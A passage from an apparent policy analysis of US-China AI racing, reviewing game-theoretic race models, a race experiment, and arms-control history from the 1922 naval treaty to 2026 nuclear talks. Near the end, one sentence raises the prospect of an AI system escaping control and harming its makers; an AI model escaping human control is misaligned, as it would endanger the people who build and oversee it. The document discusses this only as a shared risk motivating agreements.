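The relevant lead is the lead over the nearest rival, which for the best American companies is usually another American company. Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams makes the race more dangerous when all the teams know each other's capabilities.

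The model is heavily simplified. Each team decides only once, the prize is fixed, and a team far enough ahead gains nothing by hurrying. Qian found that many people in Washington think a larger lead is always better. A government that thought so would not behave like the leading team in the model.

### Luck and knowledge of the rival

In real research the stronger team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the same assumptions but let luck play a part. If one state's score is higher than its rival's by *d*, its chance of winning is

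1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*))

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With an advantage of 0.1, a state wins 65% of the time if decisiveness is 6 and 99.8% of the time if it is 60. When decisiveness is extremely high, the leader's safety again equals its lead divided by enmity. When it is low, cutting corners hardly improves a state's chances, so both sides stay careful even if they are close.

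A narrow gap is therefore most dangerous when a small advantage settles the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race becomes more decisive as researchers learn what they need to do. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published important results. Secrecy and spending grew as the uncertainty shrank. If AI systems begin to design their successors in a predictable way, an AI race could become more decisive for the same reason.

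The danger also depends on what the rivals know about each other. A state that learns its rival is far behind or far ahead competes less, but one that learns the two are close cuts back sharply on safety. In an example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if decisiveness is above about 6. Published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous.

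False estimates can also intensify a race. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this case as an illustration, but a few chosen cases cannot establish a general pattern. The case fits Qian's concern that Americans overrate China because they overlook test results.

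Emery-Xu and colleagues also model races in which the loser's carelessness adds to the danger. This makes both states less careful, because neither gets the full benefit of its own precautions. When enmity is 0.6 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, a state takes up to 30% fewer precautions if both sides contribute equally to the risk than if only the winner does. Both sides probably contribute to the risk from AI, since models behind the frontier can also do serious harm.

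### When the laggard takes the gamble

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the laggard never wins, so only the leader's caution matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), either country can be the first to deploy a risky technology. In each period, a country can use the technology and risk a disaster that harms both, or wait while both learn more about it. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race and to cause a disaster.

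A simplified case shows when a laggard will gamble. Suppose it expects to lose if it waits. Losing costs it *e*, a disaster costs it 1, and winning costs nothing. If it acts now, it wins with probability *w* and causes a disaster with probability *d*, and if neither happens it loses anyway. Gambling is better for the laggard when

*e* × (*w* + *d*) > *d*

The table uses an 11% chance of disaster.

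| Laggard | Enmity | Chance of winning | Left side of the formula | Gambles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile and capable | 0.8 | 20% | 0.25 | Yes |
| Less hostile but capable | 0.3 | 20% | 0.09 | No |
| Hostile but far behind | 0.8 | 2% | 0.10 | No |

If the hostile and capable laggard caught up, it could use an equally powerful version of the technology that it understood better, perhaps with only a 1% chance of disaster, so closing the gap would make the race safer. In the full model, Stafford and colleagues find that a gap is more dangerous than a tie when enmity and the laggard's capability are both high. The tie is more dangerous when either is moderate, and when either is very low, neither country deploys the technology before it is safe.

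China could be the capable laggard in this model, because its AI systems are good enough to matter but still behind. If so, chip controls that lengthened its lag from six months to nine might frustrate Beijing without persuading it to give up. But the model assumes that the laggard sees defeat as likely and very damaging. If Kahl is right that the two countries have different strengths, Beijing has less reason to be so desperate.

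Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one example with low enmity, the laggard stays out of the race if the most powerful version of the technology has more than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. A safety improvement that cut the chance from 18% to 16% would bring the laggard back into the race. Larger improvements eventually reduce the danger, but a small one can encourage a country to use a technology it would otherwise have avoided.

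### What people did in a simplified race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people and had them choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Depending on the group, a player who always chose unsafe development faced a 10%, 60% or 90% risk of a setback.

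The researchers registered their main hypotheses before the experiment, and the data supported none of them. Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their general attitude to risk, which the researchers measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The strongest predictor was the opponent's last move. An unsafe move raised the odds of an unsafe reply by more than 80%.

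Players who were behind also tended to make more unsafe choices. This is the finding in the paper's title, but the evidence for it is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26% in one full analysis (*p* = 0.048). In another, which left out each player's first move, the effect was smaller and could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern seems to disappear or even reverse. The researchers found the pattern only after their planned tests had failed, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

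The result fits Stafford and colleagues' account of a laggard that takes risks, though it does not test their model. A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt both countries. The players were also individuals who could not negotiate. The finding that players responded to their opponent's last move is better supported, and suggests that visible restraint by one side could encourage restraint by the other. However, players saw every move, while governments often cannot see what happens inside a foreign AI company.

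### Why a dangerous race makes a truce more valuable

None of these results shows whether rivals would accept an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements only as a way for teams to escape the race to the bottom, but their formula also gives the value of such an agreement to each side. Suppose enmity is 0.6 and both sides agree to take every precaution while still competing, as they might under a common safety standard. The leader still wins because it is ahead, but there is no disaster, so the outcome is worth 1 to the leader and 0.4 to the laggard.

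| Leader's lead | Chance of disaster without an agreement | Leader's gain from the agreement | Laggard's gain from the agreement | Laggard's gain from cheating on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.15 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

As the lead shrinks, the race becomes more dangerous and both sides gain more from an agreement. Amodei's view and the near-equality view can both be right, because a leader that is far ahead is more careful without an agreement but also has less reason to want one.

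As the last column shows, if the leader takes every precaution, the laggard can win by taking slightly fewer, and the closer behind it is, the fewer it has to give up. If both sides go back to racing whenever inspectors catch a cheat in time, inspectors in this example must catch at least 60% of attempts to deter cheating. This holds whatever the size of the lead, because the temptation to cheat grows in proportion to the value of the agreement. Catching that many may still be harder when the gap is narrow, because inspectors have less time.

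The agreement in this example lets the leader keep its likely victory, while the truce in the earlier calculation required the leader to give up its chance to win. A narrow gap should therefore matter more for an agreement on pacing or limits than for one on safety standards.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also offer the laggard an incentive to stop racing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the leader shares some of its older discoveries and the laggard stops its own research towards transformative AI, a decisive breakthrough. Each time the leader discovers something new, it passes on one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

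The pact holds only if each side prefers it to a race. The further ahead the leader is, the less it fears losing and the less willing it is to share. The laggard becomes more willing to accept the deal as it falls further behind, because it has less chance of winning. Stafford and Trager find that the pact works only for a middle range of gaps, from some minimum to some maximum, if all of these conditions hold:

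- Ordinary discoveries come often enough.
- Their benefits are moderate, so that even a distant laggard would rather do research than give up, but not so large that no deal is possible.
- Any one discovery is unlikely to be the decisive breakthrough.
- The difference between winning and losing is large enough.

In one example, each country has a 40% chance of making a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. The winner then gains 1 in every later period and the loser loses 4. The pact holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. The laggard refuses at a gap of one, and the leader refuses at a gap of three or more. If the loser's loss falls from 4 to 1, the leader has too little to fear and the pact fails at every gap.

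Higher stakes can therefore make this agreement easier, contrary to the usual assumption that they prevent rivals from cooperating. If ordinary AI advances bring only small benefits, a laggard that falls far enough behind stops racing. China seems unlikely to stop, because even second-best AI is useful to its companies and army.

A leader can sometimes persuade a laggard to stop research by sharing knowledge when payment alone would fail. If the leader only paid, the gap would grow until the laggard was no longer a threat, and the leader would then stop paying. A laggard that expected this would refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise.

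The pact still requires the country that is behind to give up any chance of reaching transformative AI first. Salib expects China to refuse permanent second place, so China may already be too close to the United States for this kind of deal. Distillation also weakens the bargain, because the United States cannot trade knowledge that Chinese companies can copy anyway.

If companies shared all their findings, none would have a lead. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models three companies developing AI that goes from automating its own engineering to outperforming the best scientists. With illustrative numbers, they reach that point in 18 months if they race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If every company published its findings immediately, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%, because no company could get ahead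 and so none would gain from hurrying. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, tied sides can still pull ahead by cutting corners. Real companies keep some findings private and publish others late, so their sharing would not remove the race as completely as in Gan's model.

### Shared danger and hidden progress

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when rivals would slow down without anyone forcing them to. In their model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. When the best AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

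A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. What happens depends on the danger of a race, measured as a rate of disaster over time:

- If the danger is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing, because each would gain more from racing.
- Between that level and (1 − *g*)α, the firms may either race or pace.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival did not.

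In the middle range, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Talks could help here even with little enforcement, much as in the stag hunt that Babic and Wong describe.

Pacing also requires the leader to let its rival catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a firm that is behind develops at full speed until the two are level, and then both move at the pace of safety research. The leader must decide whether the safety is worth giving up its lead. The table shows this trade-off for α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, with a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk whenever AI is ahead of safety. The leader starts level with safety research. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparison between rows matters.

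| Danger of a race | What two equal firms may do | Largest lead the leader would give up | Longest time a firm can hide its progress before pacing fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Race | None | Pacing always fails |
| 0.7 | Race or pace | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | Race or pace | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | Pace | Any | No limit |

A narrow gap helps the two sides reach an agreement, because the leader has less to give up. Greater danger also helps, and in this example the size of the lead no longer matters once the danger is above 1.

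The last column concerns firms that see each other's progress only after a delay, for instance because they develop models internally before releasing them. A firm can then build a lead before its rival notices. Some delay is tolerable if the danger is great enough, but with any delay it remains possible that both firms race. Amodei's proposal to let outside evaluators see companies' internal models would shorten the delay.

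Fudenberg and Koh model firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Governments that cared about harm to their citizens as well as lost profits would find pacing easier to sustain. But they would have to believe in the danger. A leader who thinks fear of AI is a hoax will act as if the danger were near zero, and in the model, danger that low leads to a race.

### How long a leader has to respond

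A narrow gap makes it harder to respond to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a monitored pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower gets 81% of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. When the leader pauses, that knowledge gradually runs out, so a follower that secretly carried on would need 12 months to catch up rather than six.

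But compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme would need only 8.6 months to catch up after one year and 5.7 months after two, even though the visible gap had not changed. To make cheating unattractive, inspectors in Gan's example need about a 32% chance of catching a secret programme in time. As the available time shrinks, they must inspect more often to keep the same chance, which costs more. Below about 6.9 months, inspections cost more than the agreement is worth to either side.

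| Countries in the pause | Time to respond at the start | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|---|
| Follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader | 12 months | Month 18.9 |
| Follower gets 41% from the leader | 7.6 months | Month 2.5 |
| Follower has equal compute and gets nothing from the leader | 4.4 months | Never starts |
| Equal countries, and only a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12 months | Month 12.4 |
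| Equal countries, and a six-month lead would be decisive | 6 months | Never starts |

The follower is six months behind in each of the top three rows, but the agreement's prospects range from a year and a half to none. China's scientific standing matters even if the model gap stays the same, because the less Chinese developers depend on American models, the less time Washington would have to react to cheating.

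These dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration and on the assumption that the leader would resume the race if it caught the follower cheating. In a version where racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather stay paused, so the risk of detection would not deter the follower. The threat to resume racing becomes credible only after about six months of safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this problem does not arise when the danger is high, because the risk of disaster itself deters firms from cheating.

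Cheaper monitoring would help near-equals most. If it cost half as much in Gan's example, each side could afford to respond within 3.45 months. The equal-compute follower needs 4.4 months to catch up, so a pause with it could begin, which it could not at full cost.

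## What the arms-control record shows about strong and weak parties

The history of arms control only loosely supports the idea that rivals accept limits mainly when they are evenly matched. In 1922 Japan agreed to keep a much smaller battle fleet than the United States, and in 1996 China signed a nuclear test ban after conducting less than a twentieth as many tests as the United States. The best example of a deal between equals is the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, but by then satellites had also made it possible to count missiles from space, so parity may not have been the only reason for it.

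### Battleships in 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed deep cuts in battleships and a ten-year halt to building new ones, according to EBSCO's *Washington Disarmament Conference*. The resulting treaty let the United States and Britain each keep about 500,000 tons of battleships and Japan about 300,000, a ratio of 5:5:3.

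Japan had wanted a larger share. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, it accepted less partly because the naval race was expensive and partly because its chief delegate, naval minister Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the limits would also shrink the American fleet. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

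Suppose, for illustration, that without a treaty the United States would have built up to a million tons and Japan to 400,000. Japan's fleet would have been larger than the treaty allowed, but only 40% the size of the American fleet instead of 60%. A weaker country can gain from a treaty that keeps it weaker if it expects to fall further behind without one.

The treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed them, because a battleship took years to build and was too big to hide. It limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies competed in those instead. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, which ended the treaty two years later. By then Japan had seized Manchuria and turned towards military rule, so it might have left even a more equal treaty. In *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, Costlow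 (2022) sees striking parallels between the world of 1922 and the world a century later.

### The American atomic monopoly

In 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed much of the country's wartime science, had expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most. They concluded that only international agreements could protect the United States from the arms race that would follow.

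The Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, would have put dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mining onwards, under an international authority. Inspectors would have looked for secret work, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs only in stages, as the controls came into force.

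The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Stalin was working on his own bomb and would not accept a plan that might lock in the American advantage, even briefly. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan on 31 December 1946, and it tested its first bomb in 1949.

The American monopoly is only part of the explanation. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, Washington was bringing its soldiers home from Europe, feared the Soviet troops who remained there and would not give up the bomb without adequate controls, while Moscow refused to give up its veto. The plan also required inspectors to move freely around one of the most closed countries in the world, since nobody could yet photograph it from space. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful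 Technology*, find the episode somewhat encouraging because it shows that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. But that support did not help the two governments agree on which of them should make concessions first.

### Missiles in 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to begin the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1968, but the talks were called off after the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia that August, according to FAS's *SALT 1*. They began in November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to 200 interceptors, later 100, for shooting down incoming missiles. The Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I, barred both sides from building new silos for long-range missiles and capped the number of missiles on their submarines, according to the Arms Control Association's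 *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

The two arsenals were roughly equal in 1972 but very different, so parity was a political judgement that neither side had a useful advantage. The Soviet Union had more missiles, and the United States was ahead in fitting several warheads to each one. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) listed criticisms that the agreements would probably face. One was that SALT I ratified "not parity but Soviet superiority", because the Soviets could catch up in multiple warheads but the Americans could no longer catch up in missiles.

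By the time the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in 1972, each could destroy the other whatever the other did, so more weapons added little safety. The physicist Garwin (1973) wrote in *Future Forces and Future Policies* that the treaty recognised the technical fact that neither country could defend its people against a missile attack, and that trying to was worse than wasteful.

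Both governments also had satellites and other sensors to check compliance from outside the other's territory, and each promised not to interfere with its rival's. Researchers had worked hard on such methods, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* explains that a joint commission dealt with disputes. This avoided the intrusive inspections that the Baruch Plan had called for, but it also affected what the two sides could limit, because satellites can count silos but not the warheads inside a missile. SALT I capped missiles, and both countries kept adding warheads to them.

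The two sides were still roughly equal when they signed the next agreement, SALT II, but the United States never ratified it, because relations collapsed after the Soviet Union sent troops into Afghanistan in 1979. Both sides nevertheless observed its main limits until 1986, according to *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article.

### China before its first bomb

In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. China was about a year away from its first test. Within days it called instead for the complete destruction of nuclear weapons and a world conference to discuss it (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*). When China announced its bomb in October 1964, it again called the treaty "a big fraud" meant to preserve the monopoly of the three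 nuclear powers (Wilson Center, 1964).

American documents show that this suspicion was partly correct. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reports that President Kennedy told his National Security Council in January 1963 that the main purpose of the test-ban talks was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. That April, the American military chiefs listed ways to make China sign, from diplomacy and blockade to a tactical nuclear strike, but they doubted that China would keep a promise made under duress. In July, Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman tried to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or let the United States do so. Khrushchev was not interested and predicted that China would become "more restrained" once it had the bomb.

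The Americans could now watch China's nuclear programme from above. Their new spy satellites completed only two successful missions before December 1960 but 24 between January 1961 and June 1963, and pilots from Taiwan flew American U-2 spy planes over the mainland. Analysts found many of the important buildings but misread them. They assumed that the first bomb would use plutonium. They also thought the uranium plant at Lanzhou was too small to make weapons-grade material, when it was only months away from producing enough for a bomb. China's first test used uranium and took them by surprise.

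Kennedy's fears also proved exaggerated. One of his advisers recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be perhaps the worst event of the 1960s. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the real balance of power in Asia, because American forces would remain far stronger. President Lyndon Johnson eventually decided to accept a Chinese bomb.

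### Why China signed in the 1990s

China could have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as a recognised nuclear power. It refused because the treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbade them to everyone else, according to Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*. In 1982 China said that if the superpowers cut their arsenals by half and stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons, it would stop too and join talks on further cuts.

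China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, although its arsenal was still far smaller than Washington's or Moscow's. By then, the two superpowers had scrapped their medium-range missiles, agreed to large cuts in long-range weapons and withdrawn many smaller ones from abroad. The United States had also made joining the treaty a condition for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Gallagher thinks this reward mattered but would not have been enough without the superpowers' restraint. China had also come to see the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to India, as a danger to itself, and most developing countries had accepted the treaty. Joining required little military sacrifice because China could keep its weapons.

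The 1996 nuclear test ban held China back more than it did the United States or Russia. China had carried out 46 tests, compared with 1,030 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union and Russia. A country that has done few tests finds it harder to design new warheads or to be sure that old ones still work. Chinese weapons experts thought the ban would cut short a planned series of tests and slow their work on warheads small enough to put several on one missile, a technology the other four recognised nuclear powers had already mastered.

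The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asked whether Chinese officials had come to believe in arms control or had merely adapted their tactics to look cooperative. On the evidence up to autumn 1995, he expected them to help the test-ban talks along for the sake of China's image, but not to sign a treaty in 1996 if it would prevent China from developing a more flexible arsenal. China then made several large concessions. It stopped insisting that the nuclear powers promise never to use the weapons first, gave up its demand for an exception for "peaceful" explosions, and let countries use evidence from their own satellites to request inspections, although few countries other than the United States had good satellites. Arnett, writing for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, called China's acceptance of the treaty a watershed in its arms-control policy.

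Scholars disagree about the reason:

- In a later book, Johnston, in *Social States*, argues that regular contact with foreign diplomats and institutions made Chinese officials more willing to accept commitments that constrained China.
- Gallagher denies that Beijing learned to think like Washington. In her account, Chinese leaders believed that the superpowers were moving towards China's own idea of a small, purely defensive arsenal, for which further tests were unnecessary.
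- *Coercive Engagement*, a study of American policy towards China, argues that the United States and its allies trapped Beijing by appealing to commitments it had already made in public.

Johnston's failed prediction counts against the idea that China accepts only treaties that require it to give up nothing. It is weaker evidence that Chinese officials had changed their beliefs, because China kept testing once or twice a year during the negotiations and signed when its leaders judged that they could do without more tests. China's later refusal to discuss limits on warheads fits Gallagher's explanation well, but it doesn't refute Johnston's, because contact between the Chinese and American armed forces shrank after the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In all three explanations, China signed before it had caught up with anyone.

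The United States pressed for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, but the Senate voted it down in 1999. In 2002, President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty. Gallagher thinks Beijing concluded that a democracy is an unreliable partner, because Congress can block a treaty that one president signs and the next president can abandon it. Dodge and Hochberg assume instead that American law would hold the United States to an AI treaty while China ignored it.

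China has not ratified the test ban either, and the United States has accused it of a secret test in 2020. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, but a very small one is hard to tell from a permitted experiment, as The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* points out.

### A growing arsenal and the same answer

The Strategist's *China and nuclear restraint* reports that President Trump proposed during his first term to turn New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, into a three-way agreement with China. In 2020 his administration tried to shame China into joining, but failed. China has refused, then and since, on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two.

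In *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, Wu (2025), a professor at Tsinghua University, traces this position to the test bans. Wu argues that the superpowers seemed to propose each ban once they had done enough testing themselves, so Chinese officials came to regard arms control as a tool for holding China back. These officials prioritize building up their forces over reassuring rivals, and they value secrecy because it protects a small arsenal.

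China's nuclear arsenal has grown from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 620 in January 2026, but China has not become noticeably keener on limits. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023. In 2024 China declined to continue the talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). After New START expired in February 2026, the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, asked China to join a new treaty. A Chinese spokeswoman called this unfair, irrational and unworkable, according to Infobae's *China ve "injusto e irracional" exigir a Pekín participar en las conversaciones* (2026). China repeated its refusal in the autumn.

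On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and announced talks on reducing nuclear risks, but they did not agree on any limits. Xi left out China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts first, though this is weak evidence that China's position has changed. Trump said the same morning that China had offered to stop building weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own. By SIPRI's figures, cited in UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*, the United States would still have about 3,000 warheads, nearly five times as many as China.

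China isn't close to nuclear parity, so nobody can yet say how it would behave if it got there. Even if it added 100 warheads a year, it would have about 1,100 by the start of 2031, less than a quarter of today's American total. Trump, by contrast, predicted in 2025 that China would catch up within five years, according to TRT World's *Beijing rejects Trump’s call to include China in denuclearisation talks with Russia*.

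China may not need to catch up with the United States before it talks seriously. Wu thinks Chinese strategists will see a shared interest in reducing nuclear risks only once they are confident that enough of their weapons would survive an American first strike. A country can reach that point with far fewer weapons than its rival. China's November 2025 arms-control white paper similarly suggests that Beijing's first concern is to make deterrence between the two countries more equal, according to an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025). Better American missile defences could therefore delay talks even as China's arsenal grew.

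| Episode | Who was ahead | Result | How others could check | What else helps explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaty, 1922 | United States and Britain, over Japan | Fixed ratios until 1936 | Battleships were too big to hide | Cost of the race, promise about Pacific bases |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States, with a monopoly | No agreement | Inspectors inside the Soviet Union | Dispute over the veto, fear of Soviet troops |
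| Partial test ban, 1963 | United States over the Soviet Union, both far over China | Superpowers signed, China refused | Sensors at a distance | Cuban missile crisis, China about to test |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Nobody clearly | Caps on missiles and interceptors | Satellites | Extra weapons added little safety |
| China joins Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1992 | United States and Russia | China keeps its weapons but promises not to spread them | China did not have to open its weapons sites | Superpower cuts, access to technology |
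| Test ban, 1996 | United States and Russia | China signed, but the treaty is not in force | Worldwide sensors and inspections | China's image, belief that it had tested enough |
| Three-way talks, 2020 | United States and Russia | China refused | Never settled | American pressure |
| US-China talks, 2024 | United States | China broke them off | Never settled | Arms sales to Taiwan |
| Shenzhen statement, 2026 | United States and Russia | Talks on risks, no limits | Nothing to check yet | Summit diplomacy, end of New START |

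### Whether parity produced the treaties

The Soviet Union refused nuclear limits in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, and accepted them in 1972, once it had caught up. This seems to suggest that parity makes agreement more likely. But between those years both countries also acquired satellites, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought them close to nuclear war. Any of these changes could explain why the Soviet Union accepted limits.

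In 1963, fear and the ability to check compliance were enough for a modest agreement without parity. The United States was still well ahead of the Soviet Union in long-range missiles, but within a year of the Cuban crisis the two countries had set up a hotline and signed the partial test ban. The ban covered the explosions that other countries could detect most easily from a distance and left out underground tests, which are harder to tell from earthquakes.

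Parity was not necessary for limits on capability either. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922, and China accepted a test ban in 1996 that froze its disadvantage. The limits of 1922, 1963, 1972 and 1996 applied mainly to battleships, silos or explosions, which outsiders could detect. Verifiability is therefore more likely than parity to be a requirement, but it doesn't guarantee a treaty, since China refused to sign the 1963 test ban even though American satellites could photograph its territory.

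How much the weaker side expects to gain by continuing to build or test weapons also seems to matter more than how far behind it is. The Soviet Union in 1946 and China in 1963 refused arms control when they were about to get the bomb, and China refused again in 2020, when it was already expanding its arsenal quickly. Japan, which feared a race it could not afford, signed a treaty in 1922, and China signed one in 1996, when it thought it had tested enough. SALT I fits less neatly, because the Soviet Union was still catching up in multiple warheads, but the agreement left it free to do so. This explanation is only a reasonable guess, because it is drawn from the few cases it is meant to explain. Those cases are also famous ones, and such lists rarely include rivals who never began to negotiate.

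Events unrelated to the military balance can delay or stop arms control, whether or not the two sides are equally strong. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed SALT by more than a year, the Soviet war in Afghanistan kept SALT II from being ratified, and a dispute over Taiwan ended the American-Chinese meetings in 2024.

### What carries over to AI

Katō's reasoning applies to chips and models. Beijing would find a cap on AI more attractive if it expected to fall further behind, and less attractive if it expected to catch up. That supports McGuire's claim that China's hope of catching up is an obstacle, but it doesn't show that a wider gap would be enough to win China's agreement. Japan kept 60% of the American tonnage, while a treaty that froze compute at today's ratio of about 16 to one would leave China with about 6% of the American total.

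Identical rules can also have unequal effects, as the test ban did. If China and the United States both stopped large training runs, American companies would still have more experience with them. China's disadvantage would probably be smaller than in nuclear weapons, because AI developers publish much of what they learn and anyone can study an open-weight model, whereas countries don't publish the data from their bomb tests.

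The Baruch Plan failed over who should move first, and the same problem arises in any deal that lets the United States keep its chip controls until it is satisfied with Chinese conduct. Beijing could reply, as Moscow did, that the stronger side should give something up at the start. To avoid this, the two sides could take small steps at the same time. Alternatively, the stronger side could restrain itself first, as the superpowers had done by 1992, though Beijing has not always responded to American restraint by accepting limits on its own forces.

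When an agreement limits things outsiders can count, competition tends to shift to things that are harder to count. Navies turned to cruisers after 1922, and missile forces turned to multiple warheads after 1972. A cap on training compute would likewise push AI companies towards algorithms and post-training. Analysts also misjudged what the Lanzhou plant could do despite having good photographs of it, and even less can be learned about a data centre from outside.

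China's demands in the test-ban talks suggest what it would ask for in return. It wanted the treaty's monitoring network to include satellites that every member could use, because the United States had its own and most countries did not. It also wanted strict rules on when inspectors could visit, because it feared they would spy. The jointly designed monitoring devices proposed for AI would partly address the concern about unequal access to monitoring.

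Nuclear weapons differ from AI in ways that make nuclear treaties an uncertain guide to AI agreements. A few hundred warheads that can survive an attack may be enough to deter a country with thousands, so a weaker nuclear power can safely stop building more. Nobody knows whether any amount of AI would similarly deter a stronger rival, so the country in second place may never feel safe unless Kahl is right that neither country can win outright.

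AI also leaves less time to negotiate than nuclear weapons did. Bush and Conant thought a lead of three or four years was short, and the present gap between American and Chinese models is less than eight months. The SALT agreements took two and a half years to negotiate, so a cap on AI capabilities could be out of date before anyone signed it. Private companies also own the leading AI models, whereas governments owned the battleships and missiles they agreed to limit.

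Agreement on AI is easier in one respect, because an AI system that escapes control could harm its own makers first. That gives governments a reason for caution that neither Stalin nor Katō had. A country's nuclear weapons mainly threaten other countries, so each side wanted its rival to have fewer and itself to have more.

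## What the record of sharing research between rivals shows

Scientists from rival countries have often worked together on the dangers of their own technologies. This contact has given governments better information about each other and practical ways to check agreements, but there is little evidence that it can make governments want an agreement. Such cooperation has also been possible between countries of unequal strength. The United States shared nuclear safety technology with a weaker Soviet Union, and its scientific exchanges with China grew fastest while China was still catching up.

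### Cold War contacts

The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, bring together scientists and public figures from opposing countries to discuss how to reduce the risk of war, above all nuclear war. The participants do not represent their governments, so they can explore ideas that officials are not ready to propose. American and Soviet scientists had met in this way for years before the test ban of 1963 and the SALT agreements of 1972. It is hard to tell how much the meetings contributed to these agreements, because the Cuban missile crisis and the arrival of satellites also made them easier to reach.

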